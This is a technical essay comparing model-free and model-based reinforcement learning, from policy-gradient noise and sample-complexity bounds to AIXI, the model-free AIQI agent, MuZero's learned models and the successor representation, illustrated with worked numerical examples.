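Demski illustrates the need for recurrence with Optimal Direct Policy Search, an algorithm by Glasmachers and Schmidhuber. As he describes it, the algorithm tries every computable policy for longer and longer periods and spends a growing share of its time on whichever has worked best. It has no model and does no planning, but it assumes recurrence, meaning that the environment keeps returning to the same states, so the effects of earlier actions eventually wear off. This assumption fails when, for example, a robot drives off the top of a staircase.

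Policy-gradient methods can work without episodes, since a learner can credit each reward to all the actions that came before it. Demski revised his essay to account for this. He thought these methods still needed situations to recur so that errors in assigning credit would average out, but he was unsure which of their assumptions were essential.

### A reward that keeps falling

Demski's example of a failure uses another of Schmidhuber's learners, which decides when to evaluate a change in its strategy. At each evaluation, it compares the average reward since the change with its lifetime average and undoes the change if the recent average is lower. Demski subtracts the time t from the reward at every step. The best actions stay the same, because the subtraction doesn't depend on what the learner does.

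Suppose the agent's first strategy earns 5 points a step before the subtraction. Over steps 1 to 10 the average subtraction is 5.5, so the strategy averages −0.5. The agent then switches to a strategy that earns 8 points a step. Over steps 11 to 20 the average subtraction is 15.5, so the better strategy averages −7.5 and the agent abandons it. The problem gets worse the longer the agent runs. After 1,000 steps of the first strategy, the lifetime average is −495.5, and a new strategy tested over the next ten steps would have to earn more than 510 points a step for the agent to keep it.

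Demski says that AIXI, the idealised model-based agent, would have no problem here. But although one model-free learner fails on this example, other model-free methods can handle it. In a policy gradient, an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's action cancels out on average. For the robot at p = 0.5, a fixed amount c contributes 0.5c half the time and −0.5c the other half. The falling reward therefore adds noise, which grows with t, but no systematic error. Alternating the two strategies from step to step would also reveal the better one, as long as each reward depended only on the current action, because a difference of 3 points outweighs a fall of 1.

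### A model, or conditions for learning?

Demski's assumptions are mostly conditions for learning, not world models. The robot can't predict what happens when it pushes a door just because it knows that runs are independent or that situations recur.

A simulator contains a transition function, but that function is outside the system being trained, which receives only samples from it, as it would from a real building. A simulator is not strictly necessary either. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) defines a simulator as a source that lets the learner query any action in any state, which is a stronger assumption than repeated trials. The paper proves that a form of Q-learning is efficient without such a simulator, although the agent still gets repeated runs of fixed length.

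The critic is harder to classify because it learns to predict, although, like a Q-learner, it predicts only returns. Its estimates may still contain information about the environment. REINFORCE can work without a critic.

Demski also made a stronger conjecture, that learning to act always requires a separate process that learns to predict. When a prediction is wrong, the learner can adjust it towards what it observed, but a reward shows only how one action turned out, not how the alternatives would have done. He called the idea intuitive and conjectural, and offered evolution as a counterexample, since it selects directly on reproductive success. The policy gradient also counts against the conjecture, because its steps point in the right direction on average without a predictor. Individual steps can be badly wrong, though, so the learner needs many of them.

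### Noise in long tasks

Suppose each run consists of H separate choices. A right choice earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an untrained policy chooses at random. With a logistic policy, ∇log π for the first choice is 0.5 if it was right and −0.5 if it was wrong. A learner that could match each reward to the action that earned it would get a gradient estimate of 1 × 0.5 or (−1) × (−0.5). Both equal 0.5, so a single run would be enough to tell which choice is right.

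A learner that credits every reward to all earlier actions multiplies by the whole return instead. The average signal is still 0.5, but the other H − 1 rewards add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(H − 1). With 101 choices, the noise is 5, ten times the signal, and reducing the error of the average to half the signal takes 400 runs, or about 40,000 actions. With 10,001 choices, it takes 40,000 runs, or about 400 million actions, so a task about 100 times longer needs about 10,000 times as many actions.

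A critic can reduce this noise by estimating an action's *advantage*, which is its Q-value minus the policy's average value in that state. In the example, the advantage of a right first choice is exactly 1, whatever happens later, so the noise disappears. But the critic must learn its estimates from the same rewards.

*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) proves similar results for a standard problem in control theory. The controller sets d inputs to keep the state, a list of n numbers, close to zero. Each new state is a linear function of the old state and the inputs, plus random noise. The model-based learner applies random inputs, fits the linear function to the results and calculates a controller from it. The model-free learner uses REINFORCE.

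The table shows how each method's excess cost over the best controller grows after a large number N of runs of H steps each. The last column uses n = 10, d = 2 and H = 100 and ignores constant factors, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | Excess cost | Relative to the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | at most nd/N | 1 |
| REINFORCE with exact advantages | at least d²n/N | 2 |
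| REINFORCE with the exact value function subtracted | at least Hdn²/N | 1,000 |
| REINFORCE with neither | at least H²dn³/N | 1,000,000 |

The comparison in the table helps REINFORCE in one respect, because Tu and Recht gave it exact values and advantages that a real learner would have to estimate. But the problems also suit the model-based method. The system is linear, as that method assumes, and control inputs carry no penalty. Tu and Recht chose this simple family of problems to be sure REINFORCE would reach the best controller.

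### When a model saves experience

With a finite table of states and no known structure, the model-based advantage in guaranteed regret shrinks to a factor of √H, where H is the number of steps per run. Jin and colleagues show that in an environment with S states and A actions, the regret of their Q-learning algorithm after T total steps is at most about √(H³SAT), ignoring constants and logarithms. The best model-based guarantee is about √(H²SAT), which no algorithm can improve on. With 100 steps per run, the Q-learning bound is therefore ten times higher. Because regret grows with the square root of T, Q-learning would need 100 times the experience to guarantee the same average regret per step.

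According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a later model-free algorithm called UCB-Advantage removed even this difference, matching the lower limit except for logarithmic factors.

Exploration matters much more in this setting than having a model. A common rule, ε-greedy, usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes a random one. Under this rule, the number of runs Q-learning needs can grow exponentially with the length of each run. For runs of 40 steps with two possible actions, Jin and colleagues cite a lower bound on the order of 2²⁰, or about a million runs. Their algorithm instead adds a bonus to the estimates of actions it has rarely tried and reduces the bonus as it gains experience. This requires counting past attempts but not predicting the next state.

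Model-free methods also use less memory. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a table of Q-values has 10,000 entries for each step of a run, while a full transition table has 10 million. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an algorithm as model-free if it needs much less memory than the full model would. It finds that model-based methods can often achieve the best possible sample efficiency but need more memory and computation.

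A model can reduce the number of runs needed by far more when the environment has a structure that the learner knows in advance. For example, a building with 30 rooms, each either clean or dirty, has about a billion possible states. But if each room's condition depends only on its own previous condition and a cleaning robot's action, 30 small rules describe how the whole building changes. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) constructs a family of environments with this kind of structure. A model-based algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of runs that grows only polynomially with their length H, while any model-free algorithm needs on the order of 2^H runs. With fewer runs, a model-free algorithm has at least a one-in-three chance, in some environment in the family, of producing a policy that falls short of the optimum by more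 than half the maximum return.

This result depends on how Sun and colleagues define "model-free". Their model-free learner sees only the numbers that a given set of candidate value functions or policies assigns to each state, so it may be unable to tell the separate rooms apart. They acknowledge that a richer set of functions could supply the missing information and avoid the need for exponentially many samples. Their model-based learner also starts with a set of candidate models that includes the true one, which is a stronger assumption than having the right value function among the candidates.

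The proofs suggest that a model reduces the experience a learner needs mainly when the model's form is known in advance. Tu and Recht build in the knowledge that the system is linear, and Sun and colleagues build in which variables affect which. Jin and colleagues build in nothing of the kind, and a model brings little benefit in their setting. Such built-in knowledge is a measurable version of what Demski calls a "better prior". If the assumed form is wrong, the model can do harm because an agent may learn to exploit the model's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the choice of whether to use a model as a trade-off between needing more real experience and taking this risk.

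### Stored experience as a model

Many model-free agents use *experience replay*, in which the agent stores each transition it observes and later applies the learning update to it again. Dyna-Q does much the same with its table of the latest result for each state and action, although researchers class it as model-based.

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, make the comparison exact. Suppose a model reproduces every transition the agent has observed, and the agent consults it only about states and actions it has already tried. The resulting updates would be the same as those from replay. A less accurate model used in the same way should therefore do no better than the stored data.

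Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this against SimPLe, a model-based agent that had learned 26 Atari games from about 100,000 actions each, or two hours of play. SimPLe's developers had reported better results than Rainbow, a form of Q-learning with replay. But Rainbow's settings suited training runs of 50 million actions, so van Hasselt and colleagues adjusted them to make the agent learn more from each action. The adjusted agent matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 actions and was about 25 per cent ahead after 100,000. It used 3.2 million replayed transitions, compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined ones. SimPLe still did at least as well in 9 of the 26 games. The reversal also shows how much these comparisons depend on tuning the baseline carefully.

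Replay can also be more stable than learning from a model's predictions. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that uniform replay of complete runs is stable for linear value estimates. Replacing the recorded outcomes with a model's predictions can make the estimates grow without limit, because the model may predict states that are rare in the stored data.

A replay memory records only what has already happened, so it cannot be used to predict the result of an untried action or search ahead from a new situation. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that an agent in a small four-room maze learned faster when it used a learned model to look several moves ahead. Old records can also mislead, because if somebody locks the kitchen door, replaying past successful pushes will keep raising the robot's estimate for pushing. Like the model in Dyna-Q, the memory is not used to choose actions, so the trained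 system cannot plan with it.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In recent results on standard benchmarks, neither model-free nor model-based agents consistently do better when given the same amount of experience. These results are also hard to interpret because many agents that researchers call model-free now learn partly by prediction.

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent called MR.Q that performs competitively across several benchmarks without planning or simulated experience. But MR.Q is not strictly model-free, because part of its network learns by predicting the environment's dynamics, as *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The same is true of DR.Q, which *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) lists as a model-free baseline even though it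 learns "model-based representations".

The same problem affects Atari 100k, a benchmark with 26 games and 100,000 actions per game. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports a score of 0.96 for MeanQ-BBF and 0.84 for BBF, the agent it builds on, where 0 is random play and 1 is average human play. Both scores are averages over the middle half of the results, so a few very easy games don't dominate them. BBF doesn't plan, but it trains its network partly to predict the network's own later representations. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 1.57 and a median of 0.71 for an agent with an explicit world model. The large difference between the mean and median shows why neither can be compared directly with 0.96.

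*NASDAQ* (2026) compares an enhanced version of Rainbow with DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined experience. DreamerV3 scored higher in BattleZone (20,300 to 12,422), but Rainbow scored higher in Amidar (223 to 97). A world model does little to help an agent find a reward it has never encountered, and DreamerV3 scored zero in Freeway, where a random player almost never earns a reward within the time allowed.

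Better evidence for strict model-free learning comes from simulated robot control. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) describes a model-free agent that performs about as well on the DeepMind Control Suite as TD-MPC2, a leading agent that plans with a learned model, after the same number of interactions. The model-free agent also runs considerably faster. However, TD-MPC2's own model-free component did relatively poorly without planning, so model-free learning needed a more sophisticated policy and critic to match planning on these tasks.

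Explicit models still seem to have an advantage when experience is scarce or expensive, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes. Such models may also help an agent anticipate gradual change. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) trained agents to collect apples from patches that gave smaller rewards the longer an agent stayed. They report that an agent with a world model learned to leave at close to the best time, which they attribute to its ability to anticipate. But they compared it with only two model-free agents, in three training runs each, and the agents also differed in ways other than whether they had a model.

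The largest recent gap between agents with and without world models appeared in an unfamiliar environment. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025) compares a mobile robot agent that has a world model with SAC, a widely used model-free method. After a million training steps, the world-model agent's return was 9 per cent higher than SAC's in the environment where both had trained and 40 per cent higher in an unfamiliar maze. The world-model agent's developers ran the comparison themselves. SAC dates from 2018, so a newer model-free agent might narrow the gap.

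## Optimal agents that predict only returns

Benchmarks cover only existing agents, but theorists can ask whether an agent that predicts only returns could match one that models its whole environment if both had unlimited computing power and experience. They usually compare agents with AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised.

### AIXI

AIXI assumes almost nothing about its environment except that a computer program could generate it. At each step, the agent takes an action a and receives a *percept* e, an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν gives the probability of each percept, given the latest action and the whole history before it. AIXI uses whole histories instead of states because it can't assume that any situation will recur.

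AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it averages over all the computable ones. This average is the *mixture* ξ:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

The last term is the probability that environment ν would respond to those actions with those percepts. The prior weight w(ν) halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that generates ν, so if one environment's shortest program is three bits longer than another's, it starts with an eighth of the other's weight. But if the next percept has probability 1 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, the first will then have 1.25 times the second's weight.

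Given a history h, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected return in the mixture, assuming that it will also act optimally afterwards:

AIXI(h) = argmax Q*_ξ(h, a)

To calculate this, AIXI considers every sequence of actions and percepts that could follow. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, looking ten steps ahead involves about a million sequences. No computer, however fast, could run AIXI exactly, because the mixture is incomputable.

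*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls AIXI the gold standard for general-purpose AI programs and argues that it reduces the field's conceptual problems to computational ones. AIXI doesn't need separate runs or recurring situations. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, explains that AIXI's estimate of its own expected return converges to the true value.

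However, AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior weights. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that a badly chosen prior can make AIXI perform poorly. Suppose a cleaning robot's prior puts nearly all its weight on an environment where leaving the dock means never receiving another reward. As long as the dock gives a small reward, the robot will stay there and never find out that its prior is wrong.

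AIXI is model-based in both learning and acting. It learns by predicting percepts, and it chooses actions by searching through its predictions.

### A model-free counterpart

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski asked whether there was an "AIXI of model-free learning", an agent that seemed as intelligent as AIXI but did not explicitly learn a model. He did not think Optimal Direct Policy Search qualified, because it needs the environment to keep returning to the same states.

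Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, propose an agent called AIQI, short for "Universal AI with Q-Induction". Like AIXI, it keeps a Bayesian mixture and works with whole histories. But its hypotheses predict returns instead of percepts. The algorithm works as follows:

1. **Calculate past returns.** Once H rewards have arrived, counting from the step of an action, AIQI calculates the action's return over those H steps. It multiplies the discounted sum by 1 − γ, which keeps the result between 0 and 1, and rounds it down to a multiple of 1/M.
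2. **Insert them into the history.** AIQI writes a return next to its action once every N steps, where N is at least H. It can't do this at every step because the latest actions don't have complete returns yet. It keeps N versions of the history, each offset by one step, so that one of them is always due for a prediction.
3. **Predict the next return.** A *return-predictor* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible return, given the annotated history and a proposed action. AIQI averages over many return-predictors and gives more weight to those that predicted past returns well.
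4. **Act.** AIQI usually takes the action with the highest expected return. With a small fixed probability τ, it picks an action at random.

Suppose the rewards are 0 or 1, the discount γ is 0.5, and AIQI looks two steps ahead. The return is then 0.5 times the first reward plus 0.25 times the second, so it can be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. With M = 4, AIQI doesn't need to round these values.

It is now step 10, and AIQI must choose between actions A and B. With N = 3, the latest return in the relevant history belongs to step 7. AIQI has two return-predictors, which had equal weight before that return arrived:

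- The optimistic one gives A an 80 per cent chance of returning 0.75 and a 20 per cent chance of returning 0, an average of 0.6.
- The pessimistic one reverses those chances, for an average of 0.15.
- Both predict that B will return exactly 0.25.

At equal weights, A has an expected return of 0.375, higher than B's. But when AIQI took A at step 7, the return was 0. The optimistic predictor had given this result a probability of 0.2 and the pessimistic one 0.8, so those are now their weights. The expected return of A falls to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.24, slightly below B's 0.25. If τ is 0.1, AIQI takes B with probability 0.95 and A with probability 0.05, without ever predicting what it will observe after either action.

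### What AIQI achieves in the long run

Kim and Lee's main theorem is that AIQI can be *strong asymptotically ε-optimal*. For any tolerance ε above zero, suitable settings ensure that, in every environment of the class under consideration,

lim sup [ V*(h) − V^π(h) ] ≤ ε with probability 1

as the history h grows. V*(h) is the best expected return that any policy could achieve from that point, and V^π(h) is AIQI's own expected return. The "lim sup" means that the gap may exceed ε for a while but not by any fixed amount forever.

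The proof relies on repeated small improvements. Suppose a machine has a red button and a blue one, and each round consists of two presses. Red followed by red gives a reward of 1, red followed by blue gives 0, and starting with blue gives 0.3. If AIQI usually presses blue second, it predicts a lower return from starting with red than from starting with blue. But random exploration occasionally makes it start with red, and sometimes press red again. It learns that a second red press gives 1, and begins to choose it. Returns after a first red press then rise, so AIQI learns to start with red too, without planning two steps ahead.

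The *one-step gap* is the most AIQI could gain by changing only its next action. Its total shortfall now is at most this gap plus γ times its expected shortfall at the next step. If the one-step gap never exceeds d, the total shortfall is therefore at most d + γd + γ²d + …, which equals d/(1 − γ).

Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI is *asymptotically ε-Bayes-optimal*, which means that the same bound holds in the mixture ξ:

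lim sup [ V*_ξ(h) − V^π_ξ(h) ] ≤ ε

AIXI achieves V*_ξ by definition, so AIQI's value eventually comes within ε of AIXI's, even when measured under AIXI's own beliefs. AIXI cannot always match AIQI's other guarantee, strong asymptotic ε-optimality. Kim and Lee cite a proof by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, achieves it in general environments for ε below 1/4.

These guarantees are weak for a practical agent because they set no time limit. With a discount of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem's conditions allow at most one random choice in 1,000 steps. They also require at least 1,000 levels of return, a horizon of 66 steps and at least 104 steps between inserted returns. With two actions, the proof applies only once the prediction error, measured as a difference in probability, is below about 10⁻¹²⁹.

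Random exploration can also be fatal. A robot that acts at random often enough will eventually drive off the top of a staircase. It can still be optimal in the theorem's sense, because no policy can earn anything from the bottom of the stairs, so the gap there is zero. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar result, that agents satisfying exact versions of this kind of optimality die with certainty.

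### The grain of truth

A Bayesian learner can be sure of converging to the truth only if its hypotheses include the truth, or a "grain of truth". For AIXI, this means that its mixture must contain the real environment. AIQI's condition is harder to meet because its returns depend on its own future actions. Its hypotheses must include the return-predictor

φ*(z | h, a) = probability of return z after h and a, if AIQI continues to act as AIQI

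But AIQI's actions depend on its hypotheses, so the condition refers to itself. Including every computable return-predictor doesn't solve the problem, because the mixture of them all is incomputable. AIQI's behaviour may therefore be incomputable too, and the true predictor may not be among the hypotheses.

AIXI has a similar problem when its environment contains another AIXI. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses a *reflective oracle* to solve the problem for interacting agents. This hypothetical device answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device, and answers at random where any definite answer would cause a contradiction. Kim and Lee let the return-predictors consult such an oracle so that AIQI's hypotheses can represent its own behaviour. The 2016 paper shows that an algorithm can approximate its results as closely as desired.

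AIQI therefore answers only part of Demski's question. He had hoped for a way to learn without modelling assumptions, and said he didn't want to assume a grain of truth. Kim and Lee remove the explicit world model but still assume a grain of truth.

With it, they extend their theorem to several AIQI agents acting together. The agents' policies converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. An agent can therefore learn a nearly optimal response to other agents without an explicit model of them.

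### Learning from somebody else's actions

A policy is *self-optimizing* for a class of environments if it becomes optimal by learning from a history that another policy produced. If any policy can do this for a given class and history-producing policy, AIXI can too. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI sometimes can't, even when a small error is allowed.

In the two-button game, suppose AIQI watches a clumsy operator who, after starting with red, presses red again only 15 per cent of the time. Starting with red therefore gives an average return of 0.15, compared with 0.3 for starting with blue. AIQI learns the operator's average returns, so it starts with blue. AIXI learns how the machine works, predicts that pressing red twice will give a reward of 1, and does so.

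This is a precise case of Demski's worry about learning by observation. AIQI correctly estimated the operator's returns, but those returns depend on both the machine's rules and the operator's habits. If AIQI took over after watching for a finite period, its own exploration could still correct the mistake, provided the grain-of-truth condition held.

### AIQI in small games

Kim and Lee compared computable versions of both agents. The AIXI version, MC-AIXI-CTW, comes from *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009). It learns to predict percepts with context tree weighting, which averages over many models that each predict the next symbol from a limited number of recent ones. It plans by sampling possible futures. AIQI-CTW uses context tree weighting to predict returns instead, and it doesn't plan.

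The tests were rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, a three-card version of poker, and a search for a goal on a four-by-four grid. Over eight training runs per agent in each test, AIQI-CTW earned more reward for the same computing time because it chose actions much faster.

The comparison doesn't show that AIQI learns more from each action, because AIQI-CTW took up to 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW up to 10,000. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee also had MC-AIXI-CTW plan less on the grid than its developers had. With far more computing time, MC-AIXI-CTW can play all three games optimally. The experiments don't test the theorem's settings either, since AIQI-CTW used at most 13 levels of return and omitted the extra spacing between inserted returns that the proof needs.

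### Self-AIXI

AIQI grew out of Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt and colleagues designed to replace AIXI's planning with self-prediction. Self-AIXI keeps the mixture ξ over environments and adds a mixture ζ over policies, which it uses to predict its own actions. It chooses

Self-AIXI(h) = argmax Q^ζ_ξ(h, a)

Self-AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected return if it afterwards behaves as it predicts it will. As its actions improve, its self-model learns from them, which raises its estimates of the return it can get. Self-AIXI is still model-based because it predicts percepts, even though it doesn't search for the best future plan.

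Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's, but their proof assumes a condition that they only conjecture. The condition limits how much larger the agent's shortfall can be after an unusual next action than after its normal one. With a discount of 0.9, the increase must stay below about 11 per cent.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI. Self-prediction can go wrong in the two-button game, where an agent that expects to press blue second sees no reason to start with red, so it may never collect the evidence that would change its expectation.

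Kim and Lee repair the convergence result by making Self-AIXI act at random at a small fixed rate. They prove that this version is asymptotically ε-optimal without the conjectured condition, where ε depends on the exploration rate. This doesn't contradict the 2025 result, which concerns an agent that doesn't explore. The exploring agent still needs its own policy to be among those it considers, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI to meet this requirement.

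### Does predicting returns require a model?

Kim and Lee conclude that long-run optimality doesn't require an explicit world model. They don't claim that AIQI lacks an implicit one. How much of a world model its return-predictors contain depends on the environment.

Predicting returns sometimes amounts to predicting every reward. In the earlier example with actions A and B, each return corresponds to only one pair of rewards. A return of 0.25 means a reward of 0 followed by a reward of 1. AIQI predicts the probability of every return, so it also predicts the probability of every pair of rewards. With coarser rounding or a different discount, several reward sequences could produce the same return, and some of this information would be lost.

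The theorem doesn't require AIQI's hypotheses to model everything the agent observes. Suppose a television plays films in the room where the robot cleans, and nothing on the screen affects the robot's rewards. AIXI's hypotheses gain or lose weight according to how well they predict the films, but AIQI's hypotheses can leave out the screen and still predict every return perfectly.

AIQI may also contain useful information that it doesn't use. After watching the clumsy operator, it can predict that a second red press will give a reward of 1. If it combined this prediction with its knowledge that it could press red twice, it would find the best strategy. But AIQI chooses its first press by comparing only the operator's average returns, so it starts with blue.

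Good return-predictors for complicated environments would plausibly simulate those environments internally. A program that simulated both the environment and the agent could calculate the returns, and it might be the shortest program that could, in which case a prior like AIXI's would favour it. But this is a conjecture. Kim and Lee prove that the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities of the returns, but this does not show how the successful hypotheses calculate them. A separate mathematical question is how much of an environment's dynamics an observer could recover from Q-values.

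AIQI also fits Demski's conjecture that learning to act depends on learning to predict, because it is essentially a critic that acts on its own predictions.

### Practical Bayesian methods

Researchers have also developed Bayesian model-free methods for ordinary reinforcement learning problems. These methods differ in which unknowns they represent with a *posterior*, a probability distribution updated with evidence.

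Bayesian Q-learning, which Richard Dearden and colleagues introduced in 1998, keeps a posterior distribution over Q-values. The cleaning robot might estimate that pushing the door is worth 6, give or take 5, and that docking is worth 2, with almost no uncertainty. It can explore by posterior sampling, but it samples a value for each action instead of sampling a whole model. As the robot gathers evidence, the distributions narrow and it experiments less.

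*Bayesian Bellman Operators* (2021) argues that existing Bayesian model-free methods misinterpret their data. A Q-learner never observes the true value of pushing the door, because each update includes its own estimate for the kitchen. If it estimates the kitchen's value as 2 instead of 10, it calculates 2.8 instead of 10 for pushing the door. A learner that treats such results as samples of the true value can become confident in a number that depends on its own guess.

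The proposed solution is to keep a posterior over the *Bellman operator*, the rule that turns any set of estimates into improved ones:

B[Q](s, a) = expected value of r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Each observed result is a noisy sample of the Bellman operator's output for the current estimates, so the learner can treat it as evidence about the operator. The method is model-free in that no component models the probabilities of the next states. But what it learns is partly information about the environment, because the Bellman operator depends on the environment's rewards and transitions. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* describes the method's average prediction as a Bayesian estimate of the true decision problem.

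*Bayesian Exploration Networks* (Fellows, Kaplowitz et al., 2023) uses a similar approach to aim for *Bayes-optimal* behaviour. A Bayes-optimal agent values an action both for its reward and for information that could help it earn more later (*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 survey). AIQI, by contrast, explores at the same rate whether or not it has anything left to learn.

Fellows and colleagues prove that model-free methods can be Bayes-optimal, but that the approximations in earlier methods could make them perform arbitrarily worse than a Bayes-optimal policy. Their own method uses neural networks to represent two kinds of uncertainty in the Bellman operator. The first comes from chance, such as a door that sometimes sticks, and the second from ignorance, such as not knowing how often it sticks. The posterior covers the second kind, which more experience can reduce. In tests,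 the method learned Bayes-optimal policies on tasks where existing model-free methods failed. Its theoretical guarantee applies only if the networks are fully optimised, and Fellows and colleagues stop short of that to keep the computation manageable.

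## What value estimates reveal about the world

A Q-value summarizes the total reward an agent expects as one number, while a transition function gives the probability of every next state. Some agents predict more than a single return but less than the whole environment. An observer can infer less about the environment from these predictions if a different environment could have produced the same ones.

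### Different models, same values

Suppose the cleaning robot's hall has a second door, which might lead to a kitchen where the robot expects a return of 10, a study where it expects 5, or a cupboard where it expects 0. In one model of the building, the door always leads to the study. In another, it leads to the kitchen half the time and the cupboard half the time. With a discount of 0.9 and no reward for opening the door, the value of opening it is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 under the first model and 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5 under the second. The robot would make the same choice with either model, even though the two models always predict different rooms.

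Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general definition of this relationship. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. A model turns v into a new set of numbers:

T[v](s) = expected value of r + γ v(s′), if π chooses the action in s

Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result in every state, for every policy and function in those sets. The two models of the door are value equivalent for the values 10, 5 and 0. They are no longer equivalent if the set also includes a function that assigns 10 to the study and 0 to the other rooms, because for that function the first model gives 9 and the second gives 0.

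Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only reduce the number of equivalent models, and that enough of them leave only the true model. With 10 states and 2 actions, a transition function has 180 free numbers, nine for each state-action pair. Two sufficiently different policies and ten functions, none a weighted sum of the others, determine all 180.

An agent rarely needs to model everything in its environment. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that a value-equivalent model can ignore whatever doesn't affect the task, such as the films playing on a television in a room that a robot is cleaning. Grimm and colleagues argue that a network with limited capacity should ignore such details. They also prove that when no available model is exactly right, the one that best fits the observed transitions may give wrong values even though another gives the right ones.

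### What MuZero's model can do

The best-known agent with a model of this kind is MuZero. Unlike its predecessor AlphaZero, it learns its model instead of starting with the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes this model as three functions:

- The *representation function* turns the observations so far into a list of numbers, the latent state.
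- The *dynamics function* takes a latent state and an action, and produces a predicted reward and the next latent state.
- The *prediction function* takes a latent state and produces a value and a probability for each action. These probabilities are the *policy prior*.

MuZero chooses a move by repeatedly applying the dynamics function to explore possible action sequences, concentrating on those with high probability under the policy prior or high estimated values.

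During training, MuZero runs the actions from a stretch of recorded play through its model. At each step, the training algorithm compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with an estimate based on later rewards and search, and the policy prior with the share of the search that each action received. It never compares a latent state with what the agent observed next. MuZero's model is therefore built for looking ahead, but it is trained only through rewards, values and policies.

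*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how accurately MuZero's learned models predict returns. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted returns almost perfectly over very short horizons, but their errors grew as the horizon approached the number of steps used in training, which was ten in the first two tasks and five in Breakout. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the agents' own behaviour.

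The errors were larger for sequences of actions the agent was unlikely to take. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate value estimates for the policies the same agents adopted later. This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, because a search won't choose a better policy if the model underestimates its value.

He and colleagues then had the agents search their models without the policy prior, using random play in the model to estimate what would follow. This failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. When they restored the prior, planning did better than the prior alone in the pole and landing tasks but not in Breakout. The prior seems to help partly by keeping the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

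In these tests, He and colleagues removed MuZero's value estimates from the search. With those estimates included, the agents played substantially better when they planned than when they followed the policy prior alone. He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values.

The findings may not apply to agents with additional training signals. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that EfficientZero, for example, also learns to predict its own next latent state. But MuZero's model is least reliable about actions the agent rarely takes, and past rewards are also least informative about those actions.

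### The successor representation

Instead of predicting only rewards and values, an agent can predict how often it will visit each state. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced this approach as the *successor representation*. For a given policy, it is a table:

M(s, s′) = expected value of Σ γᵗ × (1 if the agent is in s′ after t steps, otherwise 0), starting from s

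Multiplying each entry by R(s′), the average reward for one step in s′, gives the value of a state:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

The original robot always pushes the kitchen door and then cleans. When it starts in the hall, its expected discounted number of visits is 1.22 to the hall, including the present one, and 0.878 to the kitchen. A step in the hall earns 0.8 points on average, because the door opens four times in five and opening it earns 1 point. A step in the kitchen earns 10. The hall's value is therefore 1.22 × 0.8 + 0.878 × 10, or about 9.76, as before.

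The robot can learn M without estimating transition probabilities. After each step, it adjusts its estimate of the visits expected from its previous state towards one visit to that state plus the discounted visits it expects from its new state.

Separating visits from rewards lets the robot respond quickly when rewards change. Suppose its owner introduces a noise penalty that reduces the reward for cleaning from 10 to 1. Once the robot has the new reward, it can calculate a new value of 1.22 × 0.8 + 0.878 × 1, or about 1.85. Docking earns 2, so the robot docks on its next run, whereas a Q-learner would first have to relearn its estimates.

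If somebody locks the door instead, the robot adapts slowly. Even if it learns at once that pushing brings no reward, its table still predicts 0.878 visits to the kitchen, so it values the push at 8.78. With a step size of 0.5, each failed push lowers the predicted visits by 5 per cent, and the robot pushes 29 times before it prefers to dock, only two fewer than the Q-learner.

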